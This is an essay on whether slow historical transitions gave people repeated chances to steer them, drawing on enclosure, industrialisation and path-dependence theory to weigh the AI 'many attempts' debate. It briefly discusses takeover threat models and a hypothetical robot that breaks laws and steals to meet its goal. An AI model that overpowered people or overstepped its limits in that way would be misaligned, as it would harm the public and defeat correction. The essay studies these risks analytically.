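# Does history show transformative change that gave well-intentioned people many chances to steer it?

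## The claim, its terms and how history can test it

Transformative change is change that remakes life, work or government for most people in a society. Industrialisation is the usual example. In Britain it took several generations, from early eighteenth-century steam pumps to Victorian railway towns, and nobody planned it as a whole. Most lists also include writing, printing and electric power. People who lived through these changes often tried to influence them, for example by campaigning for factory laws or negotiating over new weapons. Some got what they wanted, but many did not, and a fair number got results they had never wanted.

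The history of transformative change now matters to an argument about the future. Some people expect a great transition, usually one driven by artificial intelligence (AI), to be slow and messy, and they infer that well-intentioned people will get many chances to correct its course. They reason that gradual change reveals problems while they are small enough for people to respond. Because no single response settles everything, people whose first response fails can try another.

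Early electrification fits the pattern rather well. Several notorious accidents killed people and did economic damage while the networks were still young. *The old AI*, a study of what early electricity can teach about governing AI, reports that these accidents spurred governments to act, even though companies such as Western Union and US Illuminating fought regulation with court injunctions. Still, any of the steps can fail. The harms of a gradual change may not become visible until late. People may see a harm but lack the power or the wish to act. And an early choice can make it difficult to change course later, which is called path dependence, so a second attempt can be much harder than the first.

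### Why some people expect many chances

People who worry about AI have argued for years over how many attempts humanity will have at getting it right. One side holds that a single decisive attempt must succeed, because once an AI system can overpower humanity, nobody could correct a mistake in its goals. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others, has written about such decisive attempts.) The other side expects many attempts, because general AI systems already exist and the early ones were far too weak to overpower anyone. On this view, each generation provides evidence about the next, and the system people fear would come late in a long series. This side concedes that nobody could recall AI once the whole economy used it, but points out that the same is true of electricity and the internet.

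Much of this question depends on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a well-known case for optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His "extremely rough" guess was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He gave the most weight to two separate beliefs, that a gradual takeoff allows correction along the way and that researchers will in fact make the corrections. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) also reports these as the main basis of his estimate. The second belief is a prediction about how people will behave.

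Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he still expected to see problems coming and to be able to work on them in repeated rounds, though he allowed for some risk at the point where AI systems first become able to take over. But he now put a different reason first, which was that he knew of no especially compelling argument that catastrophe happens by default.

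OpenAI turned a similar view into company policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) said the company used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the newer view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that OpenAI had not made clear what "continuous" meant and that its plan rested on unproven assumptions. Expecting another chance later also gives a developer less reason to hold back now. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the new framing tilted the company towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate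 danger (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI has since supplied an example for each side. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a long-running model, staff saw failures that their tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access, completing the whole chain on a small scale. Within two months, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and called for interventions broader than any one company could make.

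The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the many-chances view most fully, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, both of which they consider transformative. They distinguish four things that people tend to conflate. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, and it may require new laws and changes in how firms are organised. Harms and benefits arise mainly once people deploy AI, and from then on the pace depends on people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the long causal chain between a new capability and its social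 effects gives individuals, organisations and policymakers "many points of leverage".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities rise sharply, so they don't regard a startling new model as evidence against their argument. They also argue that a dangerous system would show its flaws in time, because organisations hand over consequential decisions only to systems that have done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it anything important to do.

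Narayanan and Kapoor cite history to support the claim that people then do respond. Companies in many industries, including American garment manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, once competed by skimping on safety because workers and customers bore the cost. That competition stopped when regulators forced the cost back onto the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an exception. Social media companies arguably neglected safety too, but regulators were slow to act, partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. In a footnote to the later guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to them, criticizes the same weakness, arguing that effects that arrive gradually at first need not stay gradual.

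*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a broader historical argument. It reviews writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds no true singularity among them. Each disruption "eventually became governable" as new norms and institutions grew up around it, though Makrehchi adds that AI carries tail risks that might not follow the pattern. The pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because a society can absorb a shock without anyone having improved the outcome. Nobody steered the Black Death. The Columbian Exchange brought what Makrehchi calls "massive demographic shifts", which for the peoples of the Americas meant death on an enormous scale, and the conquerors did most of the governing that followed.

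The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a more modest case in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He grants that progress in AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but distinguishes those that people can rationally expect to solve from those that they cannot. History might justify such an expectation if it showed that people facing comparable problems usually solved them in time.

Some people who think a slow takeoff is safer attach a condition. According to an early forum argument, slowness helps only if institutions notice the trouble and act, and their record with dangerous technologies is mixed. Gradual adoption might even make people less alarmed, since each year without a catastrophe makes those giving warnings look more foolish, and researchers taking many small steps may not stop to examine each one. Another part of the argument is that a slow takeoff changes the world as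 it goes, so an organisation or law designed at the start may be useless by the time anyone needs it.

There is also a position between one attempt and many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought (2025), envisages AI driving a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential decisions arriving in rapid succession, each hard to reverse. People would get plenty of chances, but each would concern a new problem, which is much less comforting than having as many attempts at the same problem.

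### How long past transitions took

The premise that great technological transitions have been slow is mostly correct. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to move ships and trains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the economy. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) repeats this finding. Electricity was quicker, but nearly forty years still passed between Edison's first central generating station and the gains in productivity, according to an analysis by Paul David that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before the new motors raised productivity.

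Later technologies spread faster. According to Makrehchi's figures, about a tenth of the world's population owned a personal computer by the mid-1990s, nearly two decades after the first ones appeared. The internet took about 25 years to reach half the world's population, in 2018, and smartphones had passed 60% by 2020. Generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within a year or two. The IMF likewise finds that the productivity gains from computing were larger and came faster than those from early steam.

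Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last comparison. A study they discuss found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that having access to a tool is very different from reorganising work around it. That seems right, although data from 2024 is old for this field.

The figures, though, measure ownership, use and productivity, which change at different times, and none of them shows when the important decisions were made. Even in a long transition, the time to influence those decisions can be short. Electrification may have taken forty years to show up in the statistics, while the choices that fixed who owned the networks, and on what terms, were made within the first few.

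### Terms and questions

Suppose a town plans a new road past a primary school. The council takes objections for six weeks, and a parent asks for a pedestrian crossing. A road is too small to count as transformative change, but it can illustrate the other terms. The six weeks are an *opening* (or "chance"), a period in which identifiable people could alter the outcome through feasible action. The parent is a *well-intentioned actor*, a person or group trying to do what they believe is good for others, whatever the result. If the council builds the crossing because the parent asked, and children get to school more safely, the parent's request counts as *steering*, which is deliberate action that moves the outcome of a change in a direction the actor foresaw and wanted.

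These definitions are deliberately strict. "Society could have chosen differently" does not describe an opening unless someone can say who would have done what. A good outcome reached by accident does not count as steering. The words "as they understand it" include people whose idea of the good now looks mistaken or even repellent. Without those words, we might call people well-intentioned only when they turned out to be right, which would make the claim nearly true by definition.

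Four questions then apply to any case:

1. Was there an opening?
2. Did anyone use it?
3. Did the outcome change as a result?
4. Did the change last, and did it match the intention?

A case can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If a ministry had settled every detail of the road beforehand, the six weeks were a formality and there was no opening. (Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has doubted whether anyone in 1780 had real leverage over industrialisation.) There may have been an opening that the parent never heard about. The parent may have objected in time, but if the council had always meant to build a crossing, the objection did not change the outcome. The crossing may have sent impatient drivers to a narrower street where more children walk. Or it may have worked for five years before a new council removed it.

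Someone who says that history offers many chances is answering only the first question, but the comfort people take from the claim depends on the other three as well. I suspect this is partly why optimists and pessimists talk past each other. Both can be right about the same industry if its history contains a dozen openings and things still went badly for the people working in it.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

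No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theory can show when people can still easily try again and when early choices prevent it, but not how often those conditions have occurred. Much of the impression that long transformations were messy and open comes from historians' accounts. Experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known, help us decide how far to trust that impression.

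Single case histories are the best place to look for chances to steer change, because letters, votes and rejected drafts record what people thought they could do at the time. It is harder to establish whether their actions changed the outcome, because that always depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, which nobody can observe. Studies of many cases leave out most of this detail in order to measure how often something happens. The AI transition is useful as a case because hindsight cannot yet distort it, but nobody knows how it will end.

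The choice of cases matters as much as the method. In a list of ten famous reforms that worked, every case would have an opening, somebody who used it and a memorable result, because reforms without these do not become famous. The list would look the same whether such openings occur in every transition or in one out of fifty. The five industries in which regulators ended a race to the bottom have the same weakness as evidence. Comparing them with social media helps, but six hand-picked cases cannot show how often such openings occur. Estimating that rate requires choosing cases without regard to how they turned out, and including failures and near misses, occasions when people seriously considered a change that then did not happen.

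Even then, the historical record will lack any failure that killed everyone. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. The episode now counts as a case of people taking a danger seriously in time. If they had been wrong, no historian would have survived to count it as a failure.

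## Theory: when a slow transition gives repeated chances

A slow transition does not necessarily give people more chances to steer it than a fast one. Social theorists have worked on whether it does for most of a century, usually with farming, machinery or parliaments in mind. Some give reasons to think that slowness lets people cope and correct their mistakes. Others argue that the chances are brief however long the transition lasts, or that they pass before anyone knows how to use them.

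### Slowing a change down

In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) argued that the harm a change does depends on how fast it comes compared with how fast people can adjust. He wanted to explain why the Industrial Revolution brought ordinary people so much misery along with its marvellous tools, and he began with an earlier change, the enclosure of English farmland. In much of the Midlands, villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and shared common land, where poor families grazed animals and gathered wood. Enclosure put land under one manager and ended everyone else's right to use it. A landlord who then replaced grain with sheep needed a shepherd or two instead of many ploughmen, and the families who had worked the land lost their living and often their houses.

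Polanyi accepted that enclosure made land more valuable and supplied wool to a cloth industry from which the whole country later gained. He worried about the families who lost their land in the meantime. They might find work spinning or weaving, but only if the cloth trade grew quickly enough to employ them.

Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* remarks that Polanyi "all but specifies a mathematical model". Suppose, as a simple version of that model, that enclosure will eventually displace 10,000 families and new trades can absorb 600 a year. If landlords clear 1,000 families a year, they finish in ten years and leave 4,000 families without a living. If the government limits them to 600 a year, enclosure takes nearly seventeen years and every family finds work. All the land is enclosed either way, but the delay means some of it produces less than it could for several years. The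 article complains that Polanyi's present-day admirers often ignore losses of this kind.

Polanyi believed that the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs slowed enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s until the change became bearable. They legislated against depopulation, used the royal courts against enclosers and tried to relieve the victims. In his view, governments can often choose the pace of a change even when they cannot choose its direction. Choosing the pace counts as steering, because a government that slows enclosure to spare families, and succeeds, gets an outcome it foresaw and wanted. Governments could also use this power repeatedly for as long as the change lasted.

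The laws may not have slowed enclosure at all. Polanyi himself admitted that they never seem to have stopped it or even seriously obstructed it. John Hales, who was keen on enforcement, found it impossible to collect evidence because enclosers got their own servants sworn onto the juries. A landlord could sometimes escape the penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. Parliament legislated in 1489 and 1515, but according to a local history journal from Banbury Museum, this had so little effect that Cardinal Wolsey set up commissions of inquiry in 1517. Teng, who studied the riots of the period, considers the government well-intentioned but finds that its laws failed to prevent further enclosure. The laws even encouraged rioters, who took them as official approval for tearing down hedges.

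Polanyi replied to earlier critics that a law which fails to stop a trend may still slow it. This is logically right, but applying it to enclosure requires knowing how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, and he never estimated that. The long-run record doesn't settle whether the laws slowed it. Bradley, in *The Enclosures in England*, found that farmers went on converting ploughland to pasture throughout the seventeenth century "with apparently unabated vigor". The economic historian John Munro told students at the University of Toronto that enclosure had reached 70% of England's arable land by the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Three centuries is slow, but enclosure might have taken just as long if the Crown had done nothing.

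The Crown's motives were also mixed. The Land Is Ours' *Halting and Reversing Enclosure in the 1630s* reprints an account in which the royal courts served as "means of extortion", charging offenders huge fines and then letting them carry on. In 1601, Parliament rejected a proposal to repeal the depopulation acts because most of the militia were ploughmen. Bad motives don't show that the policy failed, since a heavy enough fine would have deterred some landlords whatever the king wanted the money for. But a king who relied partly on fines for income had a reason to let enclosure continue.

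Historians also disagree about how many people needed protecting. Munro's lecture notes for the University of Toronto discuss an argument by Maurice Beresford and Ian Blanchard that depopulation was mainly a cause of the early enclosures, not a result of them. England's population had been falling since the Black Death, and landlords who could not find tenants to grow grain turned to sheep, which need little labour. Munro considers this explanation incomplete and puts more weight on a boom in English cloth exports that began in the 1460s. He grants that enclosure probably pushed out the few tenants who remained, but places most of the disruption in about a dozen Midland counties. His dates also pose a problem for Polanyi, because landlords had been enclosing land for some twenty years before Parliament passed the general statute of 1489.

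A broader objection concerns how well displaced people could adjust. Polanyi assumed that without a developed market economy nobody could count on the victims finding other work. The economic historian Gregory Clark, writing in The New York Sun's *Reconsiderations*, answers that medieval England had elaborate markets in labour and land, and that by 1200 a large class of landless people already worked for cash. Deirdre McCloskey likewise calls early markets "ubiquitous". Anne Mayhew, in *Markets to Market to Protection*, defends Polanyi on the ground that he knew about early markets and meant something narrower, a society in which markets alone govern land, labour and money. Her defence is fair to the book, but it doesn't do much for the enclosure example. A cottager looking for work needs an employer within walking distance, whether or not markets govern society as a whole. (Nor does the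 existence of wage labour show that there was enough of it.)

Polanyi's comparison of the rate of change with the rate at which people can adjust is therefore more convincing than his evidence that the Tudors applied it. A slow change is easier to bear if it gives people enough time to adjust, and a government can help only if it can enforce its laws.

Polanyi also thought that societies protect themselves without any plan. Mayhew recounts how, in Polanyi's history of the nineteenth century, workers, landowners and bankers all sought protection from the market, through factory laws and other measures, while economic liberals kept trying to extend it. Polanyi called this struggle the "double movement". In his telling, these repeated corrections gave each group part of what it had asked for but led to a result that hardly anyone had wanted. The accumulated protections gradually stopped the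 international economy from working properly. It collapsed after the First World War, and dictatorships followed in some countries.

### Learning by small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper preferred slow change for a different reason, that people can learn from it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a society to a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, in which reformers attack one pressing evil at a time. If a new unemployment insurance scheme works badly, officials can usually see the problem and can amend the scheme without disturbing much else. If a government changes the farms, the courts and the schools together and the harvest fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Popper added that rulers with sweeping plans expect complaints from everyone who loses by them, so they stop listening to complaints, including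 those that would have revealed a mistake.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that officials mostly work by small steps, and are right to. No official can list every value at stake and every possible policy, but an official can compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one of them, and use the result as evidence about the next. People can also agree on a small step without sharing the same goals. Lindblom noted that American liberals supported an extension of old-age insurance to strengthen welfare, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions.

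Learning is probably the best reason to find slow transitions reassuring. If each attempt to steer one teaches people something about the same problem, ten attempts are worth more than ten independent chances, because later attempts are better informed. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument for learning about AI safety by releasing a series of models.

But it works only if the effects of one step show before the next is due and people can undo the step. Whoever hears the complaints must also have the power to act on them, which was the difficulty John Hales ran into with his juries. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror added in 1964 that muddling through suits a society only when its present policies are broadly satisfactory and when its problems and its means of dealing with them stay much the same from year to year. Transformative change, more or less by definition, tends to alter both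 the problems and the means, so experience of regulating stagecoaches cannot have helped much with railways.

Small steps can also add up to a change that nobody can reverse. A household that buys a car can sell it again, but a city that has spent forty years building suburbs for people with cars has no comparable option, even though no single purchase or suburb committed it to cars.

### When knowledge comes too late

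David Collingridge described this problem as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could see the dust, but most of the other effects of cars had not happened yet.

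A slow transition helps a great deal with the dilemma when a harm is delayed, and rather less when the harm grows directly with use. Suppose a harm appears once a tenth of households use some product, as traffic jams might. Whether adoption takes five years or fifty, the product is about equally entrenched when people first notice the harm, though slow adoption gives them more years to act before the other nine-tenths join in. Now suppose the harm is a disease that takes twenty years to develop. If adoption takes ten years, every household has the product long before the first patient falls ill. If adoption proceeds steadily over sixty years, only a third of households have it by then.

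Collingridge recommended keeping control possible by choosing technologies that stay easy to correct, such as those whose faults show up quickly and which a society can abandon without ruinous losses. Flexibility usually requires some sacrifice at the time, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to make it. But his advice means that people have some control over how many later chances they get.

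The second half of the dilemma is a case of path dependence, which economists have shown can arise without anybody wanting it. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the more everyone else gains by joining them. A few accidents of timing, such as a dog running into the road, can put one side ahead, and soon every driver uses it, before anyone has recognized that there was a chance to choose. The result is lock-in, meaning path dependence so strong that people can hardly change the outcome afterwards. No single driver can gain by switching, and changing over requires everyone to move on the same day.

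### Short openings and steady change

The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen doubt that politics often works like the island. They point out that officials introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794 and that Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe, so drivers' own preferences had very little to do with it.

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, give a more political account of how paths begin. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices have a "substantially heightened probability" of affecting the outcome being studied. The period must be short compared with the path-dependent process it starts, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. The probability must be higher than before or after the juncture. Choices matter more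 during a juncture because the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints have loosened, which makes more options feasible. They matter less afterwards because the choice has started a process that limits later ones.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the longer a juncture lasts, meaning a period in which choices matter unusually much, the more likely it is that some constraint will return and limit what people can decide. A century of messy transition may therefore contain only a handful of years in which reformers can change its course, separated by long stretches in which their petitions have no effect. Some slow changes may contain no juncture at all. If pressure builds steadily until it passes a tipping point, somebody might have prevented the outcome by acting just beforehand, but there was no brief period in which choices mattered more than usual.

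On the other hand, a juncture always concerns a particular institution. A country's party system may be open to change while its courts carry on as before, and a single institution can reach a juncture in otherwise quiet times. A long transition can therefore contain many junctures in different parts of society. This partly supports the optimists, since people who missed their chance to shape the banks may still get one to shape the schools, though that is little help if they cared about the banks in particular.

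A juncture can also end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses as junctures that happened to restore the old arrangement, and they warn that researchers who only trace existing institutions back to their origins will overlook them. Capoccia's study of interwar democracies included crises that democracy survived as well as those in which it broke down.

A juncture gives options mainly to people who already have influence, such as political leaders, judges and senior officials. Well-intentioned outsiders have to persuade one of these people or become one, and they will have competition. Capoccia and Kelemen quote Kathleen Thelen's description of groups that watch for openings to improve their own position. An opening makes an outcome easier to change, which helps people who want a worse outcome as much as those who want a better one.

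Other scholars think this approach overstates the role of choice. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, discusses several who stress earlier conditions, among them Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who see a juncture as a shock that magnifies small existing differences between countries. If they are right, many apparent choices were largely settled before anyone made them. Capoccia answers with Thomas Ertman's account of the 1832 Reform Act, which redistributed seats in the British Parliament and gave more people the vote. People had demanded parliamentary reform without success since the mid-eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times and less so during wars or prosperity. Ertman thinks it passed after a few tumultuous years because of particular decisions, including personal ones by the Tory leaders Peel and Wellington, though other historians see a long build-up of pressure. If Ertman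 is right, only one opening in some eighty years of demand produced major reform, and that opening lasted less than a decade. Capoccia also points out that bargaining in a juncture can produce an arrangement that none of the participants preferred, in which case nobody steered the outcome.

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2009), by contrast, argues that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as abrupt ones. Its example is the House of Lords, which the Labour Party wanted to abolish when the party began in 1900. Labour had recurring opportunities to do so during the twentieth century but never took them. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the century. Together, these changes made the Lords a very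 different institution without abolishing it.

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways this kind of change happens. In displacement, people remove existing rules and bring in new ones. In layering, they add new rules beside the old, as the Conservatives did with life peers. In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because the world around them does, as when inflation lowers the real value of a minimum wage that no government raises. In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use, as American courts did when they applied an 1890 law against business monopolies to trade unions.

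If most change happens in these ways, reformers get frequent chances to act and need not wait for a crisis. This is the best theoretical support for the idea of many chances, but their opponents get just as many. Drift especially suits people who want nothing done, since they only have to block an adjustment each year while the old rule slowly stops working. Small decisions also attract little attention. A committee's decision about how to update a threshold would get far less press than a vote to abolish the House of Lords, and the people who attend the committee year after year tend to be those with money at stake.

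It is also hard to say who counts as having steered the House of Lords. The Liberals of 1911 wanted to weaken it and did. Labour's founders wanted to abolish it and would have had to settle for a century of partial victories, several of them won by other parties.

These accounts are compatible. A country can have a few brief junctures that decide who holds power and regular smaller choices in between. The many-chances view depends on how much those smaller choices can still change once the large ones have gone the wrong way.

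### The arithmetic of repeated chances

A worked example makes it easier to see how much depends on these disagreements. Suppose reformers can bring a proposal to parliament once a year for ten years, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. (The 20% is invented, and only the comparisons matter.) If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one makes no difference to the next, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

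1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

People who find repeated chances comforting presumably have something like this in mind.

Now suppose that one thing decides every attempt, such as a fixed majority that will either accept the reform or never accept it. The ten attempts then succeed or fail together, and the chance of success over the decade is still 20%. Most real cases probably lie between this and fully independent attempts. Suppose there is an even chance that parliament is closed to the reform for the whole decade, and a 40% chance of success per attempt if it isn't. Seen from the start, each attempt again has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is only about 50%. After five defeats, the reformers should be about 93% sure that parliament is closed to the reform, and they should be trying something else.

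Collingridge's dilemma suggests that each later attempt to steer a change is less likely to succeed. If the first attempt has a 20% chance of success and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is about 35%. The first two attempts account for 28 percentage points of that, and even endless further attempts would not raise the total above 35%, so in this situation acting early matters far more than persisting. Popper and Lindblom would instead expect the chance to rise as people learn, so people could still succeed after a poor start.

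All these sums assume that one success is enough. With some dangers, one failure is enough. If people must avoid a disaster on ten separate occasions, and each carries a 5% risk, the disaster strikes with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If each occasion carries a risk, a longer and messier transition is worse unless people use the time to reduce that risk. At a 5% risk each time, ten occasions would carry a total risk of about 40%, and twenty would carry 64%. If people learned enough to cut the risk to 1% each time, ten occasions would carry a total risk of just under 10%.

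The remaining assumption is that success lasts. Suppose that reformers have a 20% chance of winning a reform in any year without it, and a 10% chance of losing it in any year with it. Over a long period wins and losses must balance, so the share of years in which the reform is in force, p, satisfies 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.1 × p, which gives p = 2/3. Starting without the reform, the chance of winning it at least once within ten years is about 89%, but the chance that it is in force after ten years is about 65%. Path dependence can help reformers. If a reform becomes entrenched and the yearly chance of losing it falls to 2%, it is in force about 91% of the time in the long run.

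The case histories bear on these assumptions in different ways. British campaigners against slavery repeatedly put similar proposals to Parliament, so their record tests whether the chances were independent, and whether persistence improved the odds or only kept the campaigners trying until the odds changed for other reasons. Reform in industrial Britain tests whether gains hold, and whether adjustment can keep up with change in the way Polanyi hoped. Leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the climate bear on how fast chances shrink once industries have grown up around the source of a harm. The control of nuclear weapons and the crises before 1914 both involve a danger that people had to avoid every time. Spanish America tests whether a protective law can last when the people who must apply it profit from breaking it. Petrarch's case concerns whether a success brings what the reformer wanted,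 which the arithmetic leaves out. Studies that compare many cases come closest to replacing the invented 20% with a measured figure.

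## How historians describe long transformations, and what hindsight does to the description

Historians know how things turned out, and they could explain very little without that knowledge. But it also affects which events they mention, where they start and end a period, and how likely its outcome seems. It therefore affects how many chances to steer the change a reader finds in the record.

### Names for slow change

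The French historian Fernand Braudel thought historical time runs at several speeds. Events, such as battles and treaties, take days or months. A conjuncture, in his sense, is a movement of prices, population or trade that takes decades. The long duration (*longue durée*) covers things that hardly change for centuries, including climate, trade routes and the routines of farming and family life. In his history of the Mediterranean (1949), Braudel compared events to foam on the tide.

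The R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses imagined lives to illustrate how slowly daily life could change. A German farmer born in 1500 could have spent his whole life in one village with the same daily routine while the Reformation and printing changed Europe around him. An English labourer born in 1760 might have heard of steam engines but still been digging ditches when he died in 1820. If such lives were typical, a reformer who wanted to change how ordinary people lived could easily have died before finding out whether the reform had worked.

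Braudel's scheme gives little reason to think people can steer long transformations. Politicians act mostly at the level of events, where he thought the effects were shallowest, and nobody controls habits that last for centuries. He did allow that a war or a climatic shock can occasionally move deep structures quickly. Such a moment resembles a critical juncture but need not give anyone much choice. After the Black Death killed between 30% and 50% of England's people, the country's rulers used the Statute of Labourers of 1351 to try to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs. They had seen the change early, knew what they wanted and controlled the government, but in the R Street Institute's account they failed to enforce the statute, wages rose and serfdom crumbled.

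Reinhart Koselleck, a German historian of political language, called the years from about 1750 to 1850 the *Sattelzeit*, or saddle period, because they connected the early modern world to the modern one. He argued that words such as "progress" and "revolution" took on their present meanings in those years, as people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past and began to talk about history as something they could make. If Koselleck is right, the ambition to steer a whole society towards a new condition is fairly recent.

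*Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* (Corfield, 2014) describes a similar shift. "Revolution" had meant the turning of a wheel or a planet, and in politics it could mean a cycle of forms of government that eventually returned to the first. During the eighteenth century, more people came to think of time as a line. In 1800 an Anglican preacher rather nervously greeted the new century "without knowing whither the tide will carry us". But reformers had never needed a theory of progress. In the fourteenth century, Petrarch hoped to repair Italy by reviving the education of ancient Rome.

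The word "revolution" came to suggest an abrupt overthrow, and historians who use it for economic change tend to imply that the change was abrupt too. Corfield points out that a political revolution forces people to take sides, while industrial change can begin almost unnoticed. She prefers the term "macro-transformation" for slow economic change, though she expects the old name to survive.

"Turning point" has a different drawback. It suggests a moment when things could have gone another way, but historians choose that moment once they know the outcome. People at the time may not have known that the course of events was changing.

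### The naming of the Industrial Revolution

British writers noticed that their economy was changing long before anyone called it the Industrial Revolution. In 1728 Daniel Defoe described a "Revolution of Trade", which he said had freed the poor from dependence on landlords and let them work for money. A writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine* of 1754 thought that anyone who had toured England thirty years earlier would now find it a land of enchantment. When mechanical spinning spread from cotton to wool in the 1780s, the agricultural writer Arthur Young remarked, "A revolution is making".

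The poet Robert Southey went furthest, in a book of 1807 that he passed off as a Spanish visitor's letters. He listed the doubling of London, the new canals, the factory system and the steam engine, which he considered almost as important as printing. Corfield admires the list but notices omissions, including vaccination, population growth, the spread of literacy and the early experiments with electricity.

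These writers show that people could see a great change while it was happening, but it is much less clear that they could have done anything useful with the knowledge. They disagreed about when the change had begun and were often vague about what it was. Some worried about the wrong things. In 1783, for example, the clergyman Josiah Tucker saw women making advances to men at Bath and concluded that "revolutionary principles" were gaining ground. The motor-car commissioners later made a similar mistake when they worried about dust.

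The term "industrial revolution" came from people looking back. The French economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an industrial revolution in 1837, and Friedrich Engels used the phrase in German in the 1840s. It entered general use in English through lectures given in 1881 by Arnold Toynbee, a historian and social reformer. That was a century after the 1780s, which some later economists picked as the decade of "take-off".

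Historians have questioned the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution ever since. In the 1980s, new estimates of Britain's early growth were much lower than the old ones, and one sceptic called the revolution a myth. Others described a longer period of change, including the economic historian Jan de Vries, who traced an "industrious revolution" in household work and spending back to 1650. The myth argument has quietly disappeared, according to Corfield, but many historians now prefer to write about a long process of industrialisation.

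The dates historians choose for a transformation affect how many chances to steer it they count. Suppose a historian expects to find one serious chance per decade. They would expect seven in an industrial revolution dated from 1760 to 1830 and twenty in industrialisation dated from 1650 to 1850, although changing the dates gave the people of the time no additional chances.

In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, Patrick O'Brien uses "conjuncture" to mean a coming together of conditions that changes an economy's prospects, rather than a cycle, as Braudel does. He accepts that Britain had such a conjuncture, especially in the century after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763. But he denies that Britain's route was a model for the world, and calls it an "unexceptional discontinuity" in a well-endowed island economy.

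O'Brien divides the process into two stages. First, productive farming, accessible coal and heavy spending on the navy made sustained growth possible in Britain. New technology then produced that growth. He also argues that large English estates did not arise from efficient land markets, but were built up by landowners over centuries, partly by violently taking church and common land. The families who lost access to the land became a supply of wage labour.

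If this account is correct, several of the decisions that mattered most to industrial Britain came long before anyone was thinking about industry. A gentleman who took over monastery land under Henry VIII helped, in a small way, to create the workforce of the cotton mills, almost certainly without meaning to. By 1763 reformers could still influence how the country used its advantages and who suffered, but they couldn't change who had received the commons.

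### Printing in waves

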